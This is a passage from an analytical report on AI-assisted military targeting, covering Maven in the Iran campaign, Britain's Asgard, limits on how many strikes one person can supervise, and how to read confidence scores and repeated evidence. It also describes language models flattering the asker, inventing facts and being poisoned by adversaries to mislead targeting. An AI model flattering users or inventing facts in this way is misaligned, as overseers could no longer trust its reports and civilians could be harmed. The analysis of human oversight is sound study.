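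It is harder to work out how much of this Maven made possible. Stanley credited it with helping to strike all 13,000, and CSIS describes the first day's total as ten times what was possible before Maven. The tenfold figure is a poor guide to how many of the strikes depended on Maven, because a large force with months to prepare can hit a great many targets using slow software. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the campaign nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, which the United States carried out without Maven. The two comparisons may measure different things, such as the speed of a targeting staff and the size of a bombardment.

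If Maven really could process 5,000 targets a day, it could propose many more than American forces attacked, so something else must have limited the number of strikes. Possible limits include aircraft, munitions, intelligence and the time people took to approve each strike.

General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that more than 4,000 of the targets were dynamic, meaning they emerged during the fighting, according to Lokmat Times' *13,000 strikes, 13 US troops killed in war with Iran* (2026). That is more than 100 a day. Maven's speed should matter most for these targets, since a launcher may drive off within minutes. But the staff may also have had to rush targets planned in advance. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation of the Minab strike told the Los Angeles Times that the demand for an overwhelming first assault had left less time to finalise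 targets.

Admiral Cooper has twice described the human role in public. In a video released on March 11, he said that AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as DefenseScoop reported. On April 16, after visiting troops in the region, he told reporters that teams were using AI every day to sift information and that "humans are always in the loop in this process", according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026).

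Cooper is the officer best placed to know, and there is no good public evidence that Maven launched strikes without approval. It is not clear from the statements who approved the strikes, how long they had to decide, or how often they rejected a recommendation. Cooper's description would fit even a supervisor who had never rejected a target.

### How many were drone strikes?

Published figures don't separate drone strikes from other strikes. CENTCOM lists two kinds of attack drone, the MQ-9 and the LUCAS, alongside bombers, fighter jets, helicopters, rocket launchers and warships, and gives a single total for all of them. Tomahawk missiles, rather than drones, hit the school in Minab.

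The two drones also give a supervisor different options. A crew flies the MQ-9 from a distance and watches the target through its camera. If a bus stops beside the launcher, the crew can wait, much as a Ukrainian pilot can turn away. The LUCAS is a one-way drone that destroys itself in the attack and reportedly costs between $10,000 and $55,000. Cooper said the Americans had taken an Iranian design, replaced the insides and fired it back at Iran. A unit called Task Force Scorpion Strike used one-way drones on the first day, the American military's first use of them in combat, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Launch Operation Epic Fury* (2026). DefenseScoop mentions autonomy among the LUCAS's features, but it is unclear how closely anyone watched these drones after launch, or whether anyone could call them back.

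Drones are also used in strikes that other weapons carry out. Drone video is one of Maven's sources, so an MQ-9 may find a launcher that a jet then bombs. Until a strike is approved, the supervisor's job is much the same whichever weapon will be used.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, the new organisation mentioned earlier. Judging by its founding memo, the command seems closer to a supplier than to the global headquarters for drone strikes that its name suggests. It will have its own staff, budget and power to buy equipment, will create careers for drone specialists, and will support regional headquarters such as Central Command, according to a summary by Ryan (2026), a retired Australian general. Central Command would therefore still choose and approve targets in the Middle East, perhaps using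 drones and crews that the new command provided.

Some uncertainty remains about the Autonomous Warfare Command's role because of how Hegseth described it. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that he promised it "service-like authorities" and said that the Pentagon would "fuse procurement with operations at scale". A service, such as the Army or Navy, recruits, trains and equips forces for others to command. The closest existing model is probably US Special Operations Command, which trains and equips its own forces and mostly provides them to regional commanders, but can also run missions itself when ordered to. The Autonomous Warfare Command could conceivably acquire a similar role. Congress still has to pass the necessary legislation, and the Pentagon's target date is October 1, 2027.

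Until then, a team called Project Agincourt is doing preparatory work to connect drone makers more directly with the troops who use the drones. Owen West, who directs the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, lead the team. Choices about equipment and training can still affect supervision. The buyer of a one-way drone decides whether to pay for a radio link that would let someone call it off, and the crew's trainers decide how much time to spend on refusing a bad target.

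### Britain and NATO

NATO acquired a version of Maven in March 2025. Britain is building its own system, called Asgard, which uses AI to connect sensors with artillery, tanks, rockets and soldiers so that commanders can find and strike targets faster. The aim is to make the army "ten times more lethal", according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*. Asgard is the army's part of a wider network, the Digital Targeting Web.

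In August 2026 Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. In September he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) reports that British dependence on American technology has raised worries in Westminster about a "kill switch".

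British critics say that outsiders can't tell how much control people will have. Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, blames secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards. The complaint about secrecy has some force, since the campaign group Drone Wars UK believed that its list of the defence ministry's main AI programmes, compiled for *Killing By Code*, was the first to be published. Computer Weekly reports that the group also calls the ministry's claims about AI weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness". Its director, Chris Cole, argues that faster targeting erodes oversight and will "inevitably" kill more civilians. That outcome isn't inevitable, because a headquarters could spend the time it saves on checking, but Asgard's stated aim is more lethality.

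Part of the concern about contractors is that the ministry may not be able to judge what it buys. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* points out that testing a model's reliability takes technical expertise that the ministry's buyers have historically lacked. Without it, they can't meaningfully apply the government's own safety requirements when they sign a contract.

The government says it needs private companies and has rules to keep people in control. Maria Eagle, then a defence minister, said that the ministry must "leverage expertise" from the wider technology industry, according to UK Defence Journal's *Balancing public and private sector roles in defence AI*. Official policy promises "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". That wording could cover a person who studies every target or one who sets the limits beforehand. Each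 major defence organisation now has a senior officer responsible for AI ethics, who must make sure that staff have a clear way to raise concerns, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*.

Other recent decisions put more weight on speed. In June 2026 the government of Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor, launched a taskforce to get AI to the armed forces "safely, quickly, and responsibly", and gave it exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls, according to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. The ministry has also replaced its AI ethics panel with an "expert advisory group", according to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported in June that defence officials were considering whether to drop the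 requirement that humans always choose targets. One official told the Financial Times that Britain's adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop".

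## How many strikes can one person supervise?

In simulations, one person has managed anything from a single drone to a dozen missiles, and in American field exercises one person directed more than a hundred robots. The numbers vary mainly because the jobs were different. Someone who steers by hand can manage one drone, while someone who picks a plan and lets software carry it out can manage many more but makes fewer decisions about each. Most supervisors in a command centre don't fly anything, but they face a similar limit because every recommendation takes some of their time.

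### The fan-out formula

The norm is one person per aircraft. American civil rules don't let anyone fly or take charge of more than one small drone at a time without a waiver, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on software for controlling groups of drones. In 2019 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, described normal military practice as at least one operator per aircraft.

Researchers call the number of machines one person can manage at once "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to sort it out, including the time spent understanding the problem. The formula is:

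fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose a reconnaissance drone can search by itself for 8 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of its operator's time. One operator could supervise five such drones (8 ÷ 2 + 1). After helping the first drone, the operator has 8 minutes before it needs help again, which is enough time to help the other four.

Five drones at two minutes each fill the whole ten-minute cycle, so the operator can keep up only if they need help one after another. If two need help at once, one has to wait. A drone also waits if the operator hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add waiting time to interaction time. With two minutes of waiting, the operator can manage 8 ÷ (2 + 2) + 1 = 3 drones instead of five.

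They also cite studies in which people did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, three drones would keep the operator busy 60% of the time and four 80%, so that rule of thumb also gives a limit of three.

Even the lower figure is an upper limit. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) tested the two most common versions of the formula and found that both overestimate how many robots people manage. This is partly because operators have to guess how long a robot can be left alone. An operator who doesn't trust the drone to operate alone for eight minutes may check it after three, which leaves less time for the others.

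### From four drones to twelve missiles

Cummings and Mitchell tested their version on a simulated mission to destroy air defences. Twelve people, most of them officers or cadets, each supervised four drones. Three people used each of four versions of the software. The drones flew themselves, but the operators had to change plans when something unexpected happened and, in most versions, arm and fire the weapons. The simplest version was a table of text. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

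The estimate of how many drones one person could manage fell by between 36% and 67% when waiting time was included. Most of the waiting happened because the operator hadn't noticed that a drone needed help. This caused 72% of the waiting in the busier sessions, far more than queues did. The estimate still fell by 36% in the version that fired automatically unless the operator vetoed it, so automatic firing didn't remove the problem. In another version, the software recommended ways to spread out the workload, but people became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, but the result is a useful warning that the software's advice can distract operators.

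Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, compared earlier simulation studies. These are some of the largest numbers that one person managed:

| What the person supervised | What the software did | Most managed |
|---|---|---|
| Small drones, navigated by hand | Kept the aircraft stable | 1 |
| Small drones with an autopilot | Helped fly the route as well | 2 |
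| Strike drones | Proposed actions or plans | 4–5 |
| Munitions that search for targets | Detected targets and chose which munition should act | 8 |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Did all the flying and navigation | 12 |

The missile study has the highest number in the table, yet the review classes it as one in which a person still had to approve the software's suggestions about the mission. It therefore doesn't fit the explanation that people can manage more weapons once they keep only a veto instead of approving each action. The software in that study handled all the navigation. This is encouraging for command centres, because it suggests that automating the flying can free up time without automating the decision to strike.

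The studies are less informative about how good the decisions were. In most of them, a number of drones counted as manageable if expert observers thought the operator was coping. In one of the strike-drone experiments, operators got used to accepting the software's usually correct proposals and attacked more things that weren't targets. A count of drones per person doesn't measure such errors. When Cummings and colleagues also included penalties for missed targets and delays in their model, the best number was between two and four drones, and performance fell sharply beyond about five.

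The number of drones one person can supervise also depends on how fast they move. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) had people race to search simulated mazes with up to 18 robots. People kept about 1.5 robots working at once when the robots stopped at the first obstacle. When the robots could plan a way round, people kept about five working, or nine in mazes with fewer obstacles. Tripling the speed of the simplest robots cut the number from 2.5 to 0.9, because they reached the next obstacle sooner. A supervisor who can handle several slow reconnaissance drones may therefore struggle with the same number of fast attack drones.

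### One commander and a hundred robots

In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied people who each commanded a mixed swarm of ground and air robots during DARPA field exercises at US Army urban training sites. The commanders chose a "play", as a quarterback does in American football, and made small adjustments while the robots carried it out, according to Oregon State University, where Adams works. They didn't steer the vehicles themselves. Every ten minutes they reported their workload and how stressed or tired they felt.

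In one especially hard exercise lasting several days, the commanders were overloaded only 3% of the time, IEEE Spectrum reports. *GURU* reports that workload in the same research repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. Both can be true if the overloads were frequent but short. In an eight-hour shift, 3% would be about 14 minutes. An overload that hardly matters while the robots are searching an empty street could matter a great deal if someone has to call off an attack.

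A play also lets a commander send forty robots to surround a block with a single decision, but the commander would have to judge forty proposed targets separately, because each might be wrong for a different reason. The exercises are good evidence that one person can direct a large swarm, but not that one person can check a hundred strikes.

Newer software could make directing drones even easier. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes a system that turns one instruction into a reconnaissance mission for up to five drones. Its developers didn't test it with human operators, so its effect on workload is unknown.

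### Minutes per recommendation

For a queue of proposed targets, simple division is more useful than the fan-out formula. A hypothetical headquarters with 20 reviewers' desks, all occupied around the clock, has 480 hours of reviewing time a day. If the software produces 1,000 recommendations that day, reviewers can spend an average of about 29 minutes on each. If it produces 5,000, they have less than 6 minutes for each.

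Those two totals match the daily figures reported for Maven before and after it gained language models. To keep 29 minutes per recommendation at the higher total, the headquarters would need 100 desks, staffed by 300 people working eight-hour shifts. If it kept the 20 desks and reviewers worked at full attention for only 70% of the time, each of the 5,000 recommendations would get about four minutes.

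Averages make this look easier than it is because targets don't arrive evenly. If 500 of them came in one hour, the 20 reviewers would have less than two and a half minutes for each. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robotics paper, estimates that ten robots would take up between 9% and 31% of one operator's time on average, but warns that even with these averages, any number of them could need help at once.

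A sensible headquarters would spend more time on some recommendations than on others. Reviewers could reject an obvious duplicate in seconds and spend an hour on a building that might be a clinic. This works only if they can tell early which recommendations are doubtful, and a wrongly labelled building whose file shows no obvious problems may look like an easy case.

### Why 48 seconds is misleading

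The same sum can be done for the first day of the Iran war, when American forces struck more than 1,000 targets. An essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, puts the maximum time for human review at under 48 seconds per target. The essay doesn't show its working, but dividing 12 hours by its figure of about 900 strikes gives 48 seconds.

That is the average gap between strikes, which is different from the time available to review each one. At the same pace, twenty people working in parallel could have spent 16 minutes on each target. More importantly, reviewers can examine a planned target days or weeks before the attack. General Caine's figure of more than 4,000 dynamic targets implies that up to 9,000 of the campaign's 13,000 targets did not emerge during the fighting. No public breakdown exists for the first day, but planned targets probably made up a larger share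 that day than later in the campaign, because the attackers had chosen when to start.

The strike count can't show how carefully people reviewed the targets, since some may have had weeks of scrutiny and others less than a minute. Preparing targets early also carries a risk, because a building can change use between approval and the strike. To work out the review time, an outsider would need to know how many people checked each target, when they did it and what they looked at.

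### What else uses up attention

Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: choosing which robot needs attention, remembering what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two take longer as a person supervises more robots. A supervisor who turns from a fuel depot to a moving truck has to recall a different map, different rules and perhaps a different crew before judging anything. Cummings and Mitchell expected this switching to take time but couldn't measure it separately, because mouse clicks don't show when a person has finished reorienting.

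Screens can make the switching worse. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality display for drone fleets, points out that many existing displays put camera feeds, maps and data about each aircraft in separate places, so operators must piece the situation together themselves. A shared map like Delta's or Maven's should help. Chat messages can also distract operators. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues cite several studies in which military staff, particularly in operations centres, did worse at their main work when they tried to follow several chats at once.

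In one experiment in the same review, spoken or other audible alerts helped drone operators with the tasks the alerts were about, but not with their other tasks. An alarm for a drone that has lost its link won't help anyone notice that the target is wrong, and it may interrupt someone who was about to notice the mistake.

Tiredness builds up over a shift, and strain can persist even after the work gets easier. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones and asked them to report the colour of the one that vanished in each clip. After a small drop in the number of drones, people tended to find the task harder than if the number had been low all along. When the number jumped by eight, people were less accurate than those who had already been watching a swarm of that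 size. Spotting a missing drone in a clip is much simpler than supervising a strike, and the researchers note that software could do most such monitoring. But sudden surges are common in war, and a staffing plan based on the average day doesn't allow for them.

Cummings and Mitchell note that people lose track of a situation when they are bored as well as when they are overworked. A supervisor with almost nothing to do except wait for a rare mistake may therefore not be good at catching it.

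### When doing nothing lets the strike go ahead

The fan-out formula was designed for robots that become less useful when nobody attends to them. A weapon with a human on the loop will still attack when nobody is attending to it, so each weapon added increases the danger from divided attention.

Suppose three drones reach their targets together, and each will strike after 30 seconds unless the supervisor stops it. If a proper check takes 20 seconds, the supervisor will have finished the first and be halfway through the second when time runs out, so two strikes will go ahead without a completed check. If the drones needed approval instead, the last would wait an extra 40 seconds while the supervisor checked the other two. That delay might lose the target, which would be a real military loss, but nobody would die in a strike the supervisor hadn't had time to check.

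During the invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot system had about 15 seconds to veto its decisions, according to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues. Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. These were air-defence errors, not drone strikes, and time wasn't the only problem. The crews lacked training, and their displays were confusing and often wrong, which they had very little time to discover.

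Stopping a strike can also be harder to justify than allowing it. A supervisor who vetoes a strike has to act quickly against the machine's advice and may have to explain a missed target afterwards, while allowing the strike requires no action. In experiments with up to four simulated drones, people performed better, understood the situation better and trusted the system more when it needed their approval to act than when it acted unless they vetoed it.

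### Is the move "on the loop" unavoidable?

David Omand, a former director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argues in *Drone warfare with a moral code*, an Engelsberg Ideas essay adapted from a June 2026 talk, that hypersonic missiles and drone swarms can arrive faster than a person can assess them. A warship attacked by a swarm might have only seconds to respond. In such cases, people would set the rules beforehand, watch the system and step in if something went wrong.

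Omand also thinks this could be lawful, although a commission that Omand chaired concluded in 2014 that nobody could program autonomous weapons for ground operations to comply with the Geneva Conventions. Omand now believes developers could train AI to weigh military benefit against harm to civilians, using weights that commanders choose. The system would record those weights, and the commander who set them would answer for the result. Omand calls this "meaningful human authority, although not individual human decision".

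The record is the most attractive part of the proposal, since investigators often struggle to reconstruct what a person was thinking under fire. But it would be less useful when the system has the facts wrong. A system could give civilian lives a very high weight and still attack a house full of people because no sensor had detected them. Omand expects such systems to make fewer errors than people do now but gives no test results to support this. The argument also goes well beyond decision support, to weapons that would make the decision themselves.

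Some military writers go further than Omand. The essay on The Cove calls a human in the loop a "bottleneck" once decisions take less than 90 seconds, and says commanders can then supervise but can't meaningfully originate every decision. According to its notes, the 90-second figure is a projection by analysts, which the Pentagon has not confirmed.

Critics think supervision at such a pace exists in name only. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with Robert Sparrow, opens with the claim that AI already directs weapons "with minimal human oversight". In *Faster, not wiser*, Moffett (2026) worries that military AI reduces civilians to data points, and cites the drone attack on the Zaporizhzhia petrol station as an example of weapons beyond their operators' control. That attack apparently had no supervisor, so it is better evidence of where the trend could lead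 than of how a supervised system performs.

The two sides disagree mostly about whether armed forces have to fight at a tempo that rules out meaningful human review, and less about human limits. The Cove's essay, which urges Australia to adopt military AI faster, also warns of catastrophic error at that tempo. A ship with missiles coming towards it probably has to fight that fast, but a strike on a fuel depot can usually wait. The argument that speed is necessary is therefore much stronger for defence against incoming weapons than for most of the strikes that a command centre plans.

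Annett (2026), a research fellow at the US National Defense University, suggests in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* that commanders move between human in the loop and human on the loop as the tempo, uncertainty and risk of escalation change. A headquarters might require human approval for every strike on a building but let its air defences fire under supervision during a drone attack.

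This seems more reasonable than a single rule, as long as commanders decide in advance which strikes must always wait for approval. Otherwise, they would be most tempted to drop the approval requirement when targets were arriving fastest. The supervisor would then have to watch many more strikes at once, just after the kind of sudden jump that made people less accurate in Hunt and colleagues' experiment.

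## What can a supervisor check before approving a strike?

Even a supervisor with plenty of time can check only what the command centre has evidence about. The centre will usually have good evidence about where an object is and whether the rules allow an attack on it. It will have less evidence about what the object is and who it belongs to, and often very little about who is inside a building.

Armed forces generally expect commanders and operators to verify AI-generated targets independently, according to the Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI*. (A later section covers the legal duty.) In 2024 US Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, stressed that Maven's AI helped to find potential targets but did not verify them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *US used AI to help find Middle East targets for airstrikes*.

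### Seven claims in one recommendation

An essay on The Cove describes a hypothetical commander who receives a strike recommendation at 2:47 a.m. and has 90 seconds to approve it. An allied country supplied the model. Allied intelligence staff whom the commander has never met spent sixteen hours working out the target's routine. The screen shows a confidence score of 0.94, and the commander's legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander improvises a question for the allied staff, then approves the strike. It goes well, and the commander thinks about it for the next six months.

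The essay blames the lack of a procedure and suggests that legal officers ask, among other things, whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. This question is hard to answer for a whole recommendation, because a single line on the screen combines several claims that need different evidence. The table separates these claims for a missile launcher parked beside a warehouse.

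| Claim | What could confirm it | Does a command centre normally have this? | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the object is | A second position from another sensor, or a landmark that matches the map | Usually | Whether it has moved since |
| What it is | Closer pictures from another angle, radar, infrared | Often, if a drone is near | Whether it is a decoy or a lookalike |
| Whose it is | Positions of friendly units, markings, intercepted signals | Yes for friendly forces, patchily for everyone else | Whether an unmarked vehicle is military or civilian |
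| What people use it for now | Recent video over hours or days, people who know the place | Sometimes for planned targets, rarely for sudden ones | What goes on indoors |
| Who is nearby | Live video, records of daily routines, population data | For people in the open | People under roofs or about to arrive |
| How much harm to expect | An estimate based on the weapon, the building and the people | Yes, as an estimate | Whatever the rows above got wrong |
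| Whether the strike is authorised | Orders, rules of engagement, the no-strike list, legal advice | Yes | Whether the no-strike list is complete |

Practice varies, so the third column is a rough guide. A headquarters that has watched the warehouse for a month will have much more of this evidence than one reacting to a launcher that appeared two minutes ago.

### From a point on the map to a military target

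A drone with an ordinary camera can't measure distance directly. Software can work out a target's position from the drone's position and camera angle by extending an imaginary line from the camera until it meets a digital model of the ground. US Army operators tried one such program, OpenAthena, in February and March 2026 and used it for simulated artillery requests, according to Unmanned Systems Technology (2026).

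The method is more accurate when the camera points steeply down than when it points closer to the horizon. Over flat ground, a camera on a drone 300 metres up, tilted 45 degrees below the horizon, points at a spot 300 metres ahead, and a one-degree error in the angle moves that spot by about 10 metres. At 10 degrees below the horizon, the spot is 1,700 metres away and the same error moves it by roughly 160 to 190 metres, which could put the launcher in the next street. A supervisor can often catch this error by finding a road junction in the video and comparing it with the map.

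In The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), Dr Bentley, an expert, warned of a cruder mistake: language models occasionally "flip a digit around" or make something up. If a summary changed a latitude of 47.851 to 47.815, the target's listed position would be off by four kilometres. A supervisor could spot the error in seconds, but only by checking the summary against the original record.

Objects can be hard to identify even with a good view. Gary Beckett, a retired American F-15 pilot, recalled seeing a person with something over their shoulder and struggling to tell whether it was a rocket-propelled grenade or a farming tool, according to AFCEA's *Targeting Tomorrow*. Software might eventually do better. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, argued in 2021 that AI could reduce civilian casualties by identifying targets more accurately than people do. He cited an analysis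 that attributed about half of the American-caused civilian casualties it examined in Afghanistan to misidentification, according to The Western Journal's *More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*. This is a fair point, since pilots make mistakes too, but an army would need error rates for both pilots and software to know which is better in a particular place.

Recognising an object also doesn't show what people use it for. The fuel canisters that the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia was trained to recognise can look the same whether they supply tanks or family cars. Moffett argues that treating every canister as a target is likely to be a war crime. A supervisor approving a strike on an object labelled "fuel canister" couldn't tell from the label what it was used for either.

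The age of the information about the warehouse also matters, because the building may have held missiles in spring and school furniture by autumn. Faster software can help by getting new information to the people who need it sooner, although it will deliver an out-of-date record just as quickly. Keith Alexander, a former director of the US National Security Agency, recalled that in Iraq a redesigned process cut the delay in delivering intercepted intelligence from 16 hours to about a minute, according to MeriTalk's *Former NSA Director*.

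Cameras are least useful for checking whether people are indoors. In a Ukrainian strike, the reconnaissance drone and the attacking drone give two views of the outside of a building, but neither shows who is inside. Even if a drone has filmed the door for three hours and nobody has gone in, people who arrived the night before could still be asleep there.

The estimate of harm depends on all these answers. Suppose planners believe that two people are in the warehouse and that the chosen bomb would give each a 30% chance of dying, so they expect 0.6 deaths. If twenty people are sheltering there, the estimate should be six. A supervisor who checked only the arithmetic would find no mistake and wouldn't learn about the other eighteen people.

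The easiest claim to check is that the strike is authorised, because the headquarters already holds the orders, the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, which set out when troops may use force. But permission to attack launchers doesn't cover a water tanker that the software has mislabelled as a launcher.

### What does a confidence of 0.94 mean?

A confidence score from image-recognition software normally covers only one row of the table, what the object is. A score of 0.94 for "launcher" doesn't indicate whose launcher it is or who lives nearby. It also doesn't mean there is a 94% probability that the object is a launcher.

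Such software commonly gives each possible label a raw score, then converts these scores into shares that add up to 1. The usual conversion raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score, then divides each result by the sum of the results. If a picture scores 5 for launcher, 2 for lorry and 1 for bus, the results are about 148, 7 and 3, so the launcher's share is about 0.94.

A blurred picture of a type of farm machine absent from the software's training data might score 1 for launcher, −2 for lorry and −3 for bus. Each raw score is four lower than in the previous example, so the picture is a worse match for every label. The launcher's share is still 0.94, because it measures how much better "launcher" fits than the other available labels. Some software reduces this problem by scoring each label separately or including a label for "none of these".

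Engineers can check what a score means by collecting many objects that scored about 0.94 and counting how many were launchers. If 94% were, the software is "calibrated", but only for conditions like those in the test. If half the vehicles in the test were launchers but only one in a hundred is in the area under watch, a score of 0.94 would mean about a 14% chance of a launcher, even if the pictures were just as clear.

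### Why most alerts can be wrong

When real targets are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more mistakes than hits. For example, software might examine 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. If it detects 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 vehicles, it will flag 90 launchers and 495 other vehicles. Only 90 of the 585 alerts, or about 15%, will be correct.

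The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem:

share of alerts that are right = (d × p) ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here *d* is the detection rate, *f* is the false-alarm rate and *p* is the proportion of vehicles that are launchers. If 1,000 of the 10,000 vehicles were launchers, two-thirds of the vehicles flagged by the same software would be launchers. A supervisor therefore needs to know roughly how common launchers are in the area, but the headquarters may be using the software to find that out.

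A second sensor can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. If it has the same error rates, it will confirm 81 of the 90 launchers but only about 25 of the 495 false alarms, so about 77% of the vehicles that both sensors flag will be launchers. If it repeats the first sensor's mistakes, it adds almost no information.

| Second sensor | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
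|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Makes independent errors | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| Repeats half of the first sensor's false alarms, otherwise independent | 81 | 260 | 24% |
| Repeats every result | 90 | 495 | 15% |

The third row is probably the most instructive. When the two sensors share only half of their false alarms, most of the benefit of checking with both is lost, although a supervisor would see the same two green ticks in every case. Independent checking also has a military disadvantage, because requiring both sensors to agree rules out nine real launchers that the first one found.

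These figures are invented, and in a real headquarters analysts should remove many false alerts before a supervisor sees them. The principle also applies to the analysts. Two sources are independent if they tend to go wrong for different reasons, as a camera and a radar often do. Two programs that learned from the same pictures often go wrong for the same reasons, and two intelligence reports may rest on the same informant. A Ukrainian pilot who looks at a truck later can reliably check whether it is still there, but is less able to check whether the thing under its tarpaulin is a rocket launcher.

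Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which produced the story of Christo with Airwars. She describes the AI kill chain as a series of algorithms that "feed into one another", each with its own flaws. The pieces of evidence in Christo's file aren't independent of each other either, since having a brother who is a soldier could explain the calls, the Facebook connections and the trips past the base. In the story, enemy soldiers had also liked two of Christo's posts, but they might have been his brother's friends.

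### Andrew Moore's 15,000 items

Andrew Moore, a former director of Google Cloud AI, became Central Command's first adviser on AI in 2023, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command Hires Former Google AI Cloud Director Dr. Andrew Moore* (2023). Breaking Defense reports that he founded a start-up, Lovelace AI, and had told Congress that the Pentagon lacked urgency about putting AI into use.

In November 2026 Moore gave an example of how such a system can mislead. Someone in the military suspects a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup parked nearby may be connected to military activity. This person asks an AI system to find evidence for the idea instead of testing it. Within seconds the system returns 15,000 items that seem to confirm the suspicion, but the house may still be entirely the wrong target.

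This account comes from Young Journalists Club, an Iranian outlet that credits the news agency Fars and, in the same article, accuses the US military of deliberate crimes. The wording and emphasis may not be Moore's, but the logic of the example is sound regardless of the source.

All 15,000 items could be genuine, but the user asked for supporting evidence, so the system didn't show any contrary evidence. The article adds, apparently as its own comment, that the items may not be independent, because many could come from one original source. For example, a phone that records its location once a minute produces 15,000 entries in less than eleven days. If the phone belongs to a plumber who lives in the house, those entries are evidence only that the plumber lives there.

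The strength of the evidence depends heavily on whether the items are independent. Suppose each item is just 1% more likely to turn up if the house is military than if it is civilian. One such item barely changes the odds that the house is military. But if all 15,000 were independent, their effects would multiply (1.01 to the power of 15,000), and the odds would rise by a factor 65 digits long. Evidence as weak as a parked pickup can't justify that much confidence. If all the items repeat one fact, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.01.

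As a test, the supervisor could run the same search on the house next door. If that also returned about 15,000 items, the first total would reflect how much data the system holds about the street, and the supervisor should ignore that total.

Language models add to the problem because they tend to agree with whoever is asking (sycophancy). In GZERO Media's *Inside the Pentagon's AI war machine*, the journalist Katrina Manson says the US military knows about this and other weaknesses, but that "they do not yet have sufficient fixes". In Young Journalists Club's retelling, Moore argues that AI's speed should give people more time for judgement, including time to examine the chain of evidence and assess independent sources.

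### Explanations, source links and summaries

Some image software can highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced its label. This can expose a mistake, such as a "launcher" label based on the shadow of a tree. But if the highlight falls on a long tube on the back of a truck, the supervisor still doesn't know whether the tube holds a missile or is a drainpipe. A written explanation from a language model is weaker evidence. The model generates the explanation in much the same way as it generates the answer, so the explanation can sound sensible without describing what led to the recommendation.

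Links to sources are more useful because they let an analyst open the original report and check a date or a set of coordinates, but following them takes time. If a summary contains 40 statements, each with a link, and four are wrong, an analyst who checks five at random has a 57% chance of missing all four errors. Checking the most important statements first would be better, though a wrong date may not look important. Links also lead only to sources the summary includes, so an analyst who opened all 40 would still not find an omitted report that the warehouse closed last year.

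Khlaaf goes further in the AI Now Institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, saying that when a model relies on thousands of data points, "it wouldn't really be possible" for a person to sift through them and tell whether the output is wrong. She seems right that a person can't check everything, but a supervisor doesn't always have to. One solid fact, such as a clinic's sign at the gate, can be enough to reject a target. Finding that fact in time is difficult, and Manson thinks that faster targeting is quietly eroding the military's ability to cross-check, GZERO Media reports.

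A summary can also make a weak claim look strong. Thorne argues in *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust* that developers build language models to give an answer rather than indicate uncertainty, and that an error seems more credible than it should once an official report repeats it. In one experiment, Thorne and colleagues found that non-specialists couldn't tell a chatbot's convincing but wrong physics answers from those of real experts. The experiment didn't cover targeting, but a supervisor who doesn't speak the local dialect is also a non-specialist when judging a translation. The next section discusses the false American report about a Chinese ship's cargo, revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

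Alexander expects developers to eliminate hallucinations, or invented facts, eventually, but told the audience at an event covered by MeriTalk that bad data would always be a problem. Alexander thinks trained people are the best means of detecting it. Enemies can also plant bad data. War Room (2026), a US Army War College publication, warns that adversaries are already "polluting" particular AI platforms to make them generate false information.

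### Decoys, camouflage and unfamiliar ground

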